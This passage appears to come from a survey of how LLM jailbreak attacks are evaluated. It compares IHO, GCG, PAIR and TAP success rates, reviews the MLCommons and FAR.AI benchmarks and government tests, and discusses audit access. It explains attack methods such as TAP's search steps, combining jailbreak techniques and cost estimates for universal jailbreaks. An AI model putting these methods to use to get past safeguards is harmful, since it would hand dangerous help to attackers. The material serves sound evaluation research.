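| Llama-8B | 0.8 | 53% | 33% | 73% |
| Llama-8B | 0.5 | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.8 | 0% | 5% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.5 | 7% | 48% | 100% |

Circuit Breakers is a version of Llama-8B trained to break off into incoherent text when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG's failure against it is consistent with a weakness in GCG's loss, which rewards a prompt for making the model agree, even if the model then produces gibberish and the judge gives the reply a score of zero. IHO receives a low score for the same reply and learns to avoid the prompt that led to it.

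On the undefended Llama-8B, whether the white-box attack GCG+ or the black-box attack PAIR+ does better depends on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. GCG+ leads by 20 points when a reply must score at least 0.8, and PAIR+ leads by 8 points when 0.5 is enough. PAIR+ seems to get some harmful help on more behaviours, while GCG+ gets severely harmful help on more of them.

IHO's lead over other black-box attacks is also uneven. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, came within one behaviour of IHO on Llama-8B and beat it by 92% to 87% on a smaller Qwen model. IHO's clear advantage is on defended targets such as Circuit Breakers, where Jailbreak-R1 scored 13%.

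IHO's attacker also worked on behaviours it had not been trained on. Its success rate on the 40 new ones was 90% against Qwen-32B, 80% against Llama-8B and 72% against Circuit Breakers. These behaviours were somewhat easier, since most baselines also did better on them, but against Circuit Breakers GCG+ still succeeded on none and PAIR+ on only 12%.

### Equal replies, unequal work

The 512 replies are the ones that the judge scored for the final rate. Behind them lie very different searches:

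| Attack | Replies that count, per behaviour | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| GCG+ | The last 512 of about 25,000 | 500 steps of gradient search on the target |
| PAIR+ | 512 | None, because it never revises a prompt |
| IHO | 512 | About 1,536 earlier target replies per training behaviour |

The figure for IHO comes from dividing six cycles of 15,360 prompts by 60 behaviours. On the training behaviours, IHO had about 2,048 replies per behaviour, four times as many as PAIR+, and it used more to check its progress during training. On the new behaviours it had 512 each, but the attacker had already learned from about 92,000 replies by the same target. Spread over thousands of behaviours, that training adds few queries to each, but it adds many if an evaluator wants to test only ten.

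The baselines have handicaps too. PAIR+ runs 512 streams with one attempt in each, so its attacker gets no refusals to learn from, and a method designed to refine prompts is reduced to repeated sampling. The loss is probably modest, since most of PAIR's success in the original tests came from running many streams. GCG+ samples 50 replies at each step, so its last 512 replies come from only about ten suffixes, each differing from the previous one by a single token. It therefore samples many replies to nearly the same prompt, while the other attacks try hundreds of different prompts.

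Computation is even harder to equalise. Limbach and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each attack needs to write enough prompts for an expected success rate of 30%. IHO needed 11 prompts and PAIR+ needed 416, and they estimated that PAIR+ used 386 times as much computation as IHO. But their formula multiplies the computation for each PAIR+ prompt by 75, the number of passes that Inpainting's diffusion model makes over its text. This seems to be a mistake, because PAIR+ uses an ordinary language model. The formula applies the same factor to Jailbreak-R1. Without it, PAIR+ uses about five times as much computation as IHO, and Jailbreak-R1 uses slightly less than IHO.

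The estimate also leaves out GCG's search and IHO's training, which take the most computation. Writing the training prompts alone takes IHO about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per training behaviour, some 22 times what PAIR+ needs to write all 512 of its prompts. If GCG+ kept the original 512 candidates per step, and each came to about 60 tokens with its request and opening, its search on Llama-8B would take roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Attacks given the same number of replies can therefore use very different amounts of computation. PAIR+ may have lost partly because it used so much less, but too little computation cannot explain GCG's score of zero on Circuit Breakers.

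A more serious difference is what the attacks optimise. IHO was trained on StrongREJECT scores and then evaluated with StrongREJECT. GCG+ was evaluated the same way, but it optimised the probability of a given opening to the response. Mazeika and colleagues had warned in 2024 against scoring an attack with the measure it optimises. Limbach and colleagues checked for this problem by rescoring IHO and Inpainting with HarmBench's judge. On new behaviours against Circuit Breakers, IHO's lead shrank from 47 points to 10, and on Llama-8B a 30-point lead vanished. IHO kept leads of 20 and 25 points on two other defended models, so its training produced real gains, but smaller ones than the StrongREJECT scores indicated. The check did not include GCG+ or PAIR+.

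A judge's score can also mislead an attacker in the other direction. The researchers applied three cycles of the same training to PAIR's attacker, and its success rate rose on every target except Circuit Breakers. On that target, the average harm score on the training behaviours rose from 0.07 to 0.31 while the success rate fell. The researchers suspect that the attacker had learned to ask milder questions, which often received middling scores but never high ones.

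The study compares GCG with IHO, so its results do not settle whether access to the weights helps an attack. In a fair test, the gradient attack would optimise the same judge's score as the black-box attack, with the same variety of prompts and the same computing budget.

### A commercial model behind an API

To test IHO on a full system, the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model that its provider protects with a content filter. They had started with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account. Each attack had 128 attempts per behaviour, and a blocked request counted as an empty reply.

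Inpainting succeeded on 27.5% of behaviours and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%. An IHO attacker trained on GLM itself reached 85.0%, and one trained only on Qwen-32B reached 92.5%. If the test used the 40 new behaviours, which would fit the percentages, the two IHO attackers differ by three behaviours, too few to show that transfer is better than direct training. The researchers think the Qwen attacker may have learned more because Qwen fails more often, which gives the judge more successful attacks to reward.

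The result for the Qwen attacker matters more for query efficiency because this attacker needed no training queries to GLM. An evaluator could therefore train it on an open model and then use at most 128 queries per behaviour on the closed one. Transfer was less reliable elsewhere. When one model was much better defended than the other, attackers did worse when transferred in either direction.

GCG could not run against GLM, and the researchers did not test it with GCG suffixes generated on an open model. They tested AmpleGCG, a model trained to write such suffixes, on their open targets. It succeeded on 8% of the training behaviours on Qwen-32B, 2% on Llama-8B and none on Circuit Breakers. The high transfer rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how well unreadable suffixes work against later models.

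A human check lowered some of the success rates. One of the researchers read replies that the judge scored above 0.8 and marked each as harmful or not, without knowing which attack or target produced it. The largest reported error was for Inpainting on Circuit Breakers, where the judge's success rate was 36.7% of behaviours. That was 213% higher than the rate based on the human labels, which was 11.7%, or seven of 60.

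IHO's rate on Circuit Breakers also fell after a statistical correction for such errors, but it stayed visibly above Inpainting's, and its rate on GLM remained high. This supports ranking IHO above Inpainting more than it supports any particular percentage. A single reader did the check, looking only at replies the judge had already counted as successes and at none from GCG+ or PAIR+. IHO's 62% on Circuit Breakers is therefore the judge's figure, and the true rate is probably lower.

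### What weights add to an evaluation

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that outside evaluators should have more than query access to a model. They say white-box attacks are stronger and more efficient, and that many black-box attacks are only indirect versions of them. The image attack by Ilyas and colleagues fits this description well, since it used thousands of queries to estimate gradients.

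The argument is less convincing for language models because text has no smooth gradient to follow, and Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive there. They cite transferred GCG suffixes as among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude-2, but Zou and colleagues' best success rate on Claude-2 was 2.1%. IHO's results considerably strengthen the case that black-box attacks can compete. They don't undermine Casper and colleagues' narrower claim that the two kinds of attack find different failures, since a search that writes readable prompts is very unlikely to produce the seemingly nonsensical strings that GCG finds.

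An evaluator with access to a model's internal states can also attack by changing those states directly, instead of searching for words that would change them. Casper and colleagues expect this to make some failures easier to find, and report evidence from image models that robustness to such attacks carries over to ordinary inputs. The Munich study included a Llama model trained against attacks on its internal states, which provides a test of whether the same is true of language models. GCG+ succeeded on only 10% of behaviours against this model, but IHO succeeded on 55%. The training evidently did not make the model robust to everything a user can type, though it may not have made it fully robust to internal attacks either.

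The better arguments for giving evaluators a model's weights concern evidence that a failure is absent, and have little to do with jailbreak rates. No finite number of queries can prove that absence, but studying the model's internals can at least provide evidence of it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's opinions. An evaluator limited to queries can collect conversations in which the model does not pander to conservatives or liberals. An evaluator with access to internal states can test whether any classifier can identify the user's side from those states. If none can, the model has no apparent basis for treating the two differently. These methods are still imperfect, and a classifier may fail only because it was built to detect the wrong pattern.

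Fine-tuning tests measure a different risk, that someone could remove a model's refusals by training it further. Researchers have almost entirely undone the refusal training of large models with a small number of harmful examples, which shows that the training had hidden the dangerous ability without removing it. This risk matters most for a model whose weights may leak or whose developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and even an efficient prompt search cannot measure it.

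Access to the weights can also help a developer find the cause of a failure. With only a list of successful jailbreaks, the developer can train the model to refuse them but may leave the underlying fault in place. The HarmBench model that resisted GCG better than PAIR shows how narrow such a repair can be, even when the examples keep changing during training.

### What a test of the weights can miss

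A white-box attack on a language model tests the model without the filters that a commercial service adds. Limbach and colleagues could not apply GCG to two targets with an added detector, but IHO ran unchanged and succeeded on 55% of training behaviours on one and 35% on the other. The detector lowered IHO's success rate by roughly 30 points on each target, a reduction that an attack on the weights would not have shown.

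*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access on similar grounds. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and adds that the same test works on any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access and shows how the system behaves in practice. But the test shows behavior in practice only if the evaluator queries the version the public uses, with the same filters and settings. Even then, as Casper and colleagues point out, an evaluator who sees only the final output cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter intervened. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit need not be enough to answer every question.

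*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for black-box methods on practical grounds, because companies are disclosing less about their models and outside users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss. However, a company could give evaluators deeper access without releasing its model. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that would run an evaluator's gradient or fine-tuning methods on the company's own servers, so that nobody outside could copy the weights. These interfaces are hard to design, because some calculations reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. Evaluators could also work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

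In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited". METR's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 that September fits that description. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had ten business days of access through an API that showed the model's reasoning. It also had internal benchmark scores and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff.

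Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive "employee-like access". It is unclear whether this lets the team compute gradients or fine-tune a model, since a company may restrict which employees can handle its weights. Anthropic says the purpose is deep access to its information. Casper and colleagues would class this as "outside-the-box" access, meaning knowledge of how a company builds and tests its models. Such knowledge can help an evaluator choose what to attack, but it can't replace a white-box attack.

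Deeper access can also make a result harder for others to check. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the automation of research rather than jailbreaks. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An outsider can at least try to repeat a black-box test on a public model if the evaluator has released the attack and the provider has not changed the model since.

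## Two public tests built from known jailbreaks: MLCommons and FAR.AI

An adaptive attack such as PAIR or IHO generates different prompts for each target model, so two models are not tested on the same prompts. In a template-based test, the evaluator chooses the forbidden requests and jailbreak techniques before the first query, so every model receives identical prompts.

This design suits institutions that must compare many models or defend their results to others. A developer cannot blame a bad score on an attacker's lucky search. The evaluator knows the number of prompts in advance and can estimate the cost. A company can rerun the test after each update and keep the records for an auditor. MLCommons, an industry consortium, and FAR.AI have both published such tests. MLCommons applies its techniques one at a time, while FAR.AI combines them.

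### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, and it grew out of a project to standardise speed tests for machine learning. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, that it released in October 2025. The test has two stages. In the baseline stage, the target answers 1,200 public requests covering 12 kinds of hazard, without any jailbreak. In the attack stage, a program rewrites each request once with every technique, or "tactic", and the target answers the rewritten versions. The same judge marks each reply in both stages as violating or non-violating. The safety score is the share of non-violating replies, and the headline result is

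resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

Across 39 text models, the average safety score fell from 79.89% without attacks to 60.07% under attack. The score is the percentage of replies that the judge did not mark as violating. All 39 models scored lower under attack, but one of five models that also accept images scored higher. MLCommons also gives each model one of five grades by comparing its rate of violating replies with that of a reference model. Under attack, the grade fell for 35 of the 39 text models, and six of those dropped two grades.

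MLCommons tested only open-weight models, and it chose them for convenience. It started from a popular ranking of such models and skipped any that did not run easily on its system. It also withheld the names of the models it tested, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose one.

The gap can be misleading without the two scores used to calculate it. Requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, 6.4 points, but also the lowest safety score under attack, 52.9%. The models already answered many of these requests without a jailbreak, so the attacks had less room to lower the score.

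Averaging over tactics can also hide a model's weakness to a few of them. Every tactic counts equally, although two had a large effect on the average score and the weakest had almost none. Suppose a model has a baseline score of 80%, two of 19 tactics defeat it every time, and the other 17 change nothing. Its score under attack is 17/19 × 80%, or 71.6%, so its gap is only 8.4 points, even though an attacker who knows either of the two tactics would always succeed. Goel and colleagues accept that an attacker needs only one success and say that the score is not an assessment of risk.

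The judge is a more serious problem. On a set of 921 items rewritten with the attack tactics, it passed 17.1% of violating replies as safe and flagged 29.7% of non-violating replies. Goel and colleagues argue that the signal is stable enough for grading, and using one judge for every model helps keep comparisons between models fair. But the gap compares baseline replies with replies to attacks, and the judge's error rates appear to differ between the two. If the 29.7% false-alarm rate also applied to baseline replies, the judge would have flagged at least that share of them, even if all were harmless. It flagged only 20.1%, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there.

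If the measured error rates do apply to the attacked replies, the true share of violating replies, t, satisfies

0.399 = 0.829t + 0.297(1 − t)

which gives t ≈ 19%. That is about the same as the share the judge flagged without any attack. The 921 items may not be typical of the replies in the full test, and some tactics cut some models' scores by more than 30 points, so the attacks probably did real damage. But an unknown part of the 19.8-point gap could come from the judge, and the finding that all 39 models did worse under attack is less secure than it looks.

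### What MLCommons changed in 2026

MLCommons had planned a full version 1.0, with public scores, for the first quarter of 2026. In February it published a method instead, stating "This is not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they held back scores because nobody had measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. An average error rate could hide a kind of attack on which the judge usually fails.

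They also criticise how version 0.5 chose and labelled its attacks. Without an agreed classification, a test tends to include too many attacks in well-known styles such as role-play and too few in less familiar ones, and an auditor cannot check a claim of broad coverage. If the mix of attacks changes between releases, a better score may mean only that the new attacks were weaker.

The new method classifies each prompt by how it manipulates the model rather than by the harm it requests. Every prompt belongs to exactly one category, so two organisations should label it the same way. Future releases are meant to report results by category, generate attacks with code that others can audit, and measure the judge's errors for each family of attacks. These changes would make the benchmark easier to defend, but they have not yet produced a score. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as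 its draft jailbreak benchmark.

### How FAR.AI combines 67 techniques

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests named commercial models for reusable, or universal, jailbreaks. It began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They consist of 23 core strategies, which carry the forbidden request; 21 additions that support it, such as a persona; 17 transformations, such as encodings; and six scripted follow-up messages. The follow-ups are the same whatever the target replies, so the test remains static.

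A list of 67 techniques sounds short enough for a developer to block one by one. Combining them changes the scale of the problem. An attacker who uses three different techniques in order has

67 × 66 × 65 = 287,430

possible sequences. This is an illustrative upper bound on triples, since many are unusable and changing the order often makes no difference. FAR.AI's rules require one core strategy and allow at most one transformation and one follow-up. Ignoring order, they leave at most 18,285 combinations of exactly three techniques.

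The real test has 21 additions. Each can be present or absent, which alone gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible sets. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid combinations, too many for a developer or an evaluator to check. Adding techniques does not always strengthen an attack, since some had no effect or lowered the success rate.

FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, also spread evenly, but with additions that had worked well in the past. The target's responses never influenced these choices during the test, though the red-teamer had in effect learned from earlier targets.

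The 360 behaviours, which the paper calls attacker goals, cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are harmful even without a stated motive, and outside experts reviewed them. The other half state their harmful purpose more openly. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360, while the other three models each complied with at most one. Almost all successes in the main test therefore come from the jailbreaks, unlike those against the models MLCommons tested.

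Running every combination on every behaviour would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI used a three-stage filter instead, and applied it separately to each model and domain:

1. Try each combination on eight behaviours from the domain, and keep it if it works on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new behaviours, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 behaviours in the domain. A combination that works on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak.

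The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model, compared with at most 9,000 queries for PAIR's test on 100 behaviours. But PAIR searches for a separate prompt for each behaviour, while FAR.AI wanted methods an attacker could reuse.

### What a universal jailbreak cost

The four main targets were the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in July 2026. FAR.AI tested them through their commercial interfaces, so the results cover the companies' filters as well as the models. The headline cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In an appendix, FAR.AI also estimates what an attacker with its tools would spend to find the first one.

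| Target | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average spent per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
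| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 2%. The same domains were weak under both methods, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The low dollar figures don't include the years of practice behind the expert's choices.

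The estimate of the first jailbreak's cost assumes an attacker who goes through the combinations one at a time. The attacker tries each on eight behaviours, and runs a full check with 103 samples only if at least four attempts succeed. The expected cost is

C = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

Here c is the average price of an attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first check. N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. D is at least 1 and raises the cost when successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

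Cheap early checks save the attacker money. Running the full check on every combination would cost an estimated $719 instead of $102 for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, and an estimated $6,200 instead of $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in cyber.

The two measures can also rank domains differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with a jailbreak costing $24 by a simple average. The appendix's estimate for cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok.

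FAR.AI also mixes the measures when it claims that costs varied "over a hundredfold", because it compares the $58 average with the $14,200 bound from the appendix. If we use only the appendix's figures, the bound is 24 to 139 times the cost of breaking the two weaker models in the domains where they failed. The gap is still very large, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the estimate.

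The $14,200 figure mainly reflects how much FAR.AI tested and does not measure how strong Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is. The same number appears wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. If the 1,000 random combinations were a simple random sample, finding no successes would leave a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the share that work. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would still allow up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Finding one by random search would be expensive, but someone with a better method might do it for much less.

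The biology results for Grok and Gemini are less certain. Members of FAR.AI's team checked 600 replies by hand and found that the automated judge rarely raised a false alarm but missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a combination that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge cannot have missed a third of successes for every combination, because FAR.AI found ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Filters could also explain the zeros, since those on Grok and Gemini each blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model replied. The judge's misses are less likely to explain the zeros on Claude and GPT, because after a second review the team found no true jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen replies from earlier models by the same two companies.

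### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which a model should have defences good enough to stop any known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably getting dangerous help. Other developers already use and have publicly described such defences, including filters on requests and replies and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks protections its competitors have, but that passing does not show it is secure.

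Repeating the test can show what a developer has fixed. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert combinations fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. An overall score would not have shown the improvement in biology.

### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). Under "a common jailbreaking technique", the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

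A difference of 86 points is too large to be noise, but it comes from testing only one technique. A developer that had blocked that technique would do well even if many others still worked. The comparison also served a political purpose. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". Others can check such a claim more easily when the test uses a known technique, provided that they have the prompts and settings.

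CAISI's later evaluations vary in what they cover. NIST reported on the cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics abilities of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. NIST's July 2026 *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* does discuss safeguards. It calls the results "mixed" and says the model would assist with developing cyber exploits. "Mixed" cannot be compared with DeepSeek's 94%. A series of government tests would show a trend only if each one repeated the same attacks and published the rates.

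Other governments are involved in similar work. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is a partner in the MLCommons benchmark. In China, the state research institute CAICT rated nine of 15 models medium-risk in July 2025, although ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its standard a condition of public contracts. This would give developers a strong reason both to fix known weaknesses and to train for the test.

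### Can developers train against the list?

Nasr and colleagues object to static tests because a developer can block published prompts without stopping new ones. This objection applies here too, and Timm and colleagues largely accept it for exact wordings. They rewrote most of the public techniques because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared versions.

Some developers don't do even that much. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request sent without a disguise. But a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on it unchanged, and attacks by low-skilled users succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The developer could have trained the model against that prompt but had not, and a static test is an easy way to catch such neglect.

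Building prompts by combining parts makes the test harder to memorise. An evaluator can draw 1,000 new combinations for each round, and a model that has learned to refuse the old prompts gains little unless it also recognises their parts. But the list of parts is finite, and a developer can generate millions of training examples from it, as FAR.AI suggests doing to improve safeguards. This is reasonable for a minimum standard, because the aim is to fix known weaknesses. It becomes a problem when someone treats the score as an estimate of how the model would handle a technique outside the list.

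An evaluator could test for overfitting directly by keeping some techniques secret. If seven of the 67 were held back, about 29% of the ordered triples would contain at least one technique that the developer had never seen. A model that refused combinations of the published techniques but failed on those containing a secret one would have learned little beyond the published list. Neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI has reported such a comparison, so it is not yet known how far combining techniques prevents overfitting.

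MLCommons does not publish its attacks or name the papers they came from, and it planned to use hidden requests in version 1.0. But it describes the attacks privately to the owners of the models it tests, and FAR.AI gave the frontier companies an unredacted report before publication. This is responsible, since it lets the companies fix the faults before criminals can exploit them, but it also reveals the attacks to the developers who could train against them. Even without disclosure, a company that runs a closed model can record the test prompts as they arrive. Keeping the attacks secret from almost everyone else also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they were selected fairly.

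The test is still static, even with new combinations and secret techniques. FAR.AI excluded attacks that search against a live target because running them on so many combinations and behaviours would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, on which static attacks tend to stop making progress. An adaptive attack is therefore most likely to overturn the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

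## Fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

In June 2026, a month before FAR.AI's static test found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin published a study of static and adaptive attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. The revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), reports that fixed disguises almost never worked, while an adaptive tree search jailbroke Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of behaviours and Fable 5 on 5.0%. The search did better than the fixed disguises only partly because it reacted to the target.

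### Four attacks on 7,826 behaviours

Nicola Franco, who heads AI4I's security lab, reached the models through their standard interface and saw only the text they returned. The 7,826 behaviours fall into ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. An open-weight Qwen model without refusals wrote the prompts wherever an attack needed a writer. The four attacks had very different budgets:

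| Attack | How it produces prompts | Most queries per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | Applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings, split-up requests and role-play | 6 |
| PAP | Rewrites the request once with a human persuasion technique, without seeing a reply | 1 |
| PAIR | Revises prompts in 8 streams of up to 12 attempts | 96 |
| TAP | Grows a tree of prompts three levels deep | 24 |

The revision also tests the newer Fable 5.1, but only with PAP and TAP. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it.

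A fast scorer guided the searches and flagged possible successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four judges classified it as harmful. This review could remove the scorer's false positives but could not recover successes the scorer had missed.

No one checked the results by hand on a large scale, but Franco read a small random sample of the Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had marked harmful. About a fifth of them opened like refusals but then gave the forbidden content, so a reviewer who read only the openings would have wrongly overruled the judges on those replies.

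### How TAP searches

TAP stands for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built it as an extension of PAIR. Each PAIR stream revises one prompt at a time. TAP writes several revisions of each prompt and drops the weak ones, in rounds of four steps:

1. The attacker reads the history of each surviving prompt and writes several new versions.
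2. An evaluator model discards any version that no longer asks for the forbidden information.
3. The program sends the remaining versions to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and starts the next round from them.

The second step keeps the attacker from using up the query budget on harmless requests, which easily get a friendly reply.

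Mehrotra and colleagues tested each part of their attack against GPT-4 Turbo on 50 behaviours. The full attack succeeded on 84% and averaged 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries, partly because off-topic prompts could crowd useful ones out of the next round. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though they allowed 40 repeats of the search. The 12-point drop without the check is only six behaviours and could be chance, but the check clearly saved queries.

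AI4I used a much smaller tree than the original, with three new versions per prompt, at most four survivors and three rounds. If its software follows the published algorithm, a search can send at most

3 + (3 × 3) + (4 × 3) = 24 queries

TAP's original settings allowed up to 340 queries. With those settings, it succeeded for 60% of behaviours on Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and used 116 queries on average. AI4I's rates therefore measure what a short search can find on newer models, and a longer search would probably find more.

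### What each attack found

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (part of the test set) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The h4rm3l campaign made 46,956 attempts on each of the two older models, and the judges confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Its success rates look especially low because Franco counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt but a whole TAP search as one. If every h4rm3l success was on a different behaviour, the attack succeeded on 1.0% of behaviours for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, still far below TAP's rates.

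TAP also needs fewer queries per jailbreak than h4rm3l. Even if every search had used all 24 queries, TAP would have needed about 282 queries per jailbreak on Opus 4.8 and 478 on Fable 5, compared with 587 and 2,762 for h4rm3l.

Feedback does not explain all of TAP's successes on Fable 5. Franco sorted them by round and found that 247 of 477 came in the first, before the attacker had seen a reply. PAIR's early results showed the same pattern. TAP's first-round prompts differ from h4rm3l's mainly because a model writes a new one for each behaviour and can invent a context that suits it.

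The PAP results support the same conclusion. PAP receives no feedback, yet on Fable 5.1 a single persuasive rewrite did nearly as well as a full tree search. Franco reports that adaptive and persuasive attacks, including PAP, produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. PAIR and TAP, the two attacks that react to the model's replies, produced 76% and 92% on their own.

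TAP's narrow lead over PAIR is less certain than its lead over h4rm3l. PAIR stops when the fast scorer flags a reply as a success, but the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR replies flagged on Opus 4.8. About 1,800 of PAIR's 4,346 searches on that model therefore probably stopped on a false positive. On cybersecurity requests, PAIR did better than TAP, by 18.5% to 11.4%.

### How many judges must agree

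The judges differed widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of all flagged replies, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. The number of votes required therefore has a large effect on the rates, shown here for TAP and PAP combined:

| Target | One vote needed | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
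| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its rank is fairly secure. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but much better if all five are required.

The original June version of AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used a majority vote of three judges and reported a success rate above 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. One judge had confirmed nearly every reply it was given, so a reply usually needed only one more vote to count as a success. The revised version used a stricter panel and reported a rate of 8.52%. The drop probably reflects the change of panel rather than a change in the model.

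### Why safety training stops some attacks and misses others

Franco concludes that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical". Disguising the words of a request hardly works any more, but changing who appears to be asking, and why, still works.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the two causes of such failures that NIST's taxonomy later adopted. They call the conflict between a model's training aims competing objectives. The RLHF objective that OpenAI used for an earlier model shows how it arises. In simplified form, training maximises

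J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[log π(z)]

Here r is the score that the preference model gives to reply y to prompt x. The second term penalises the trained model π for moving away from π₀, the model before RLHF. The third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text z. Only the first term can reward a refusal, and it also rewards helpfulness. If a prompt makes refusal an unlikely continuation, the second term penalises refusing.

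To test whether following instructions can override refusal, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. The attack succeeded on 8 of 32 forbidden requests (25%), while a control with the instructions reversed succeeded on none. This is good evidence that it can, although the evidence rests on eight successes.

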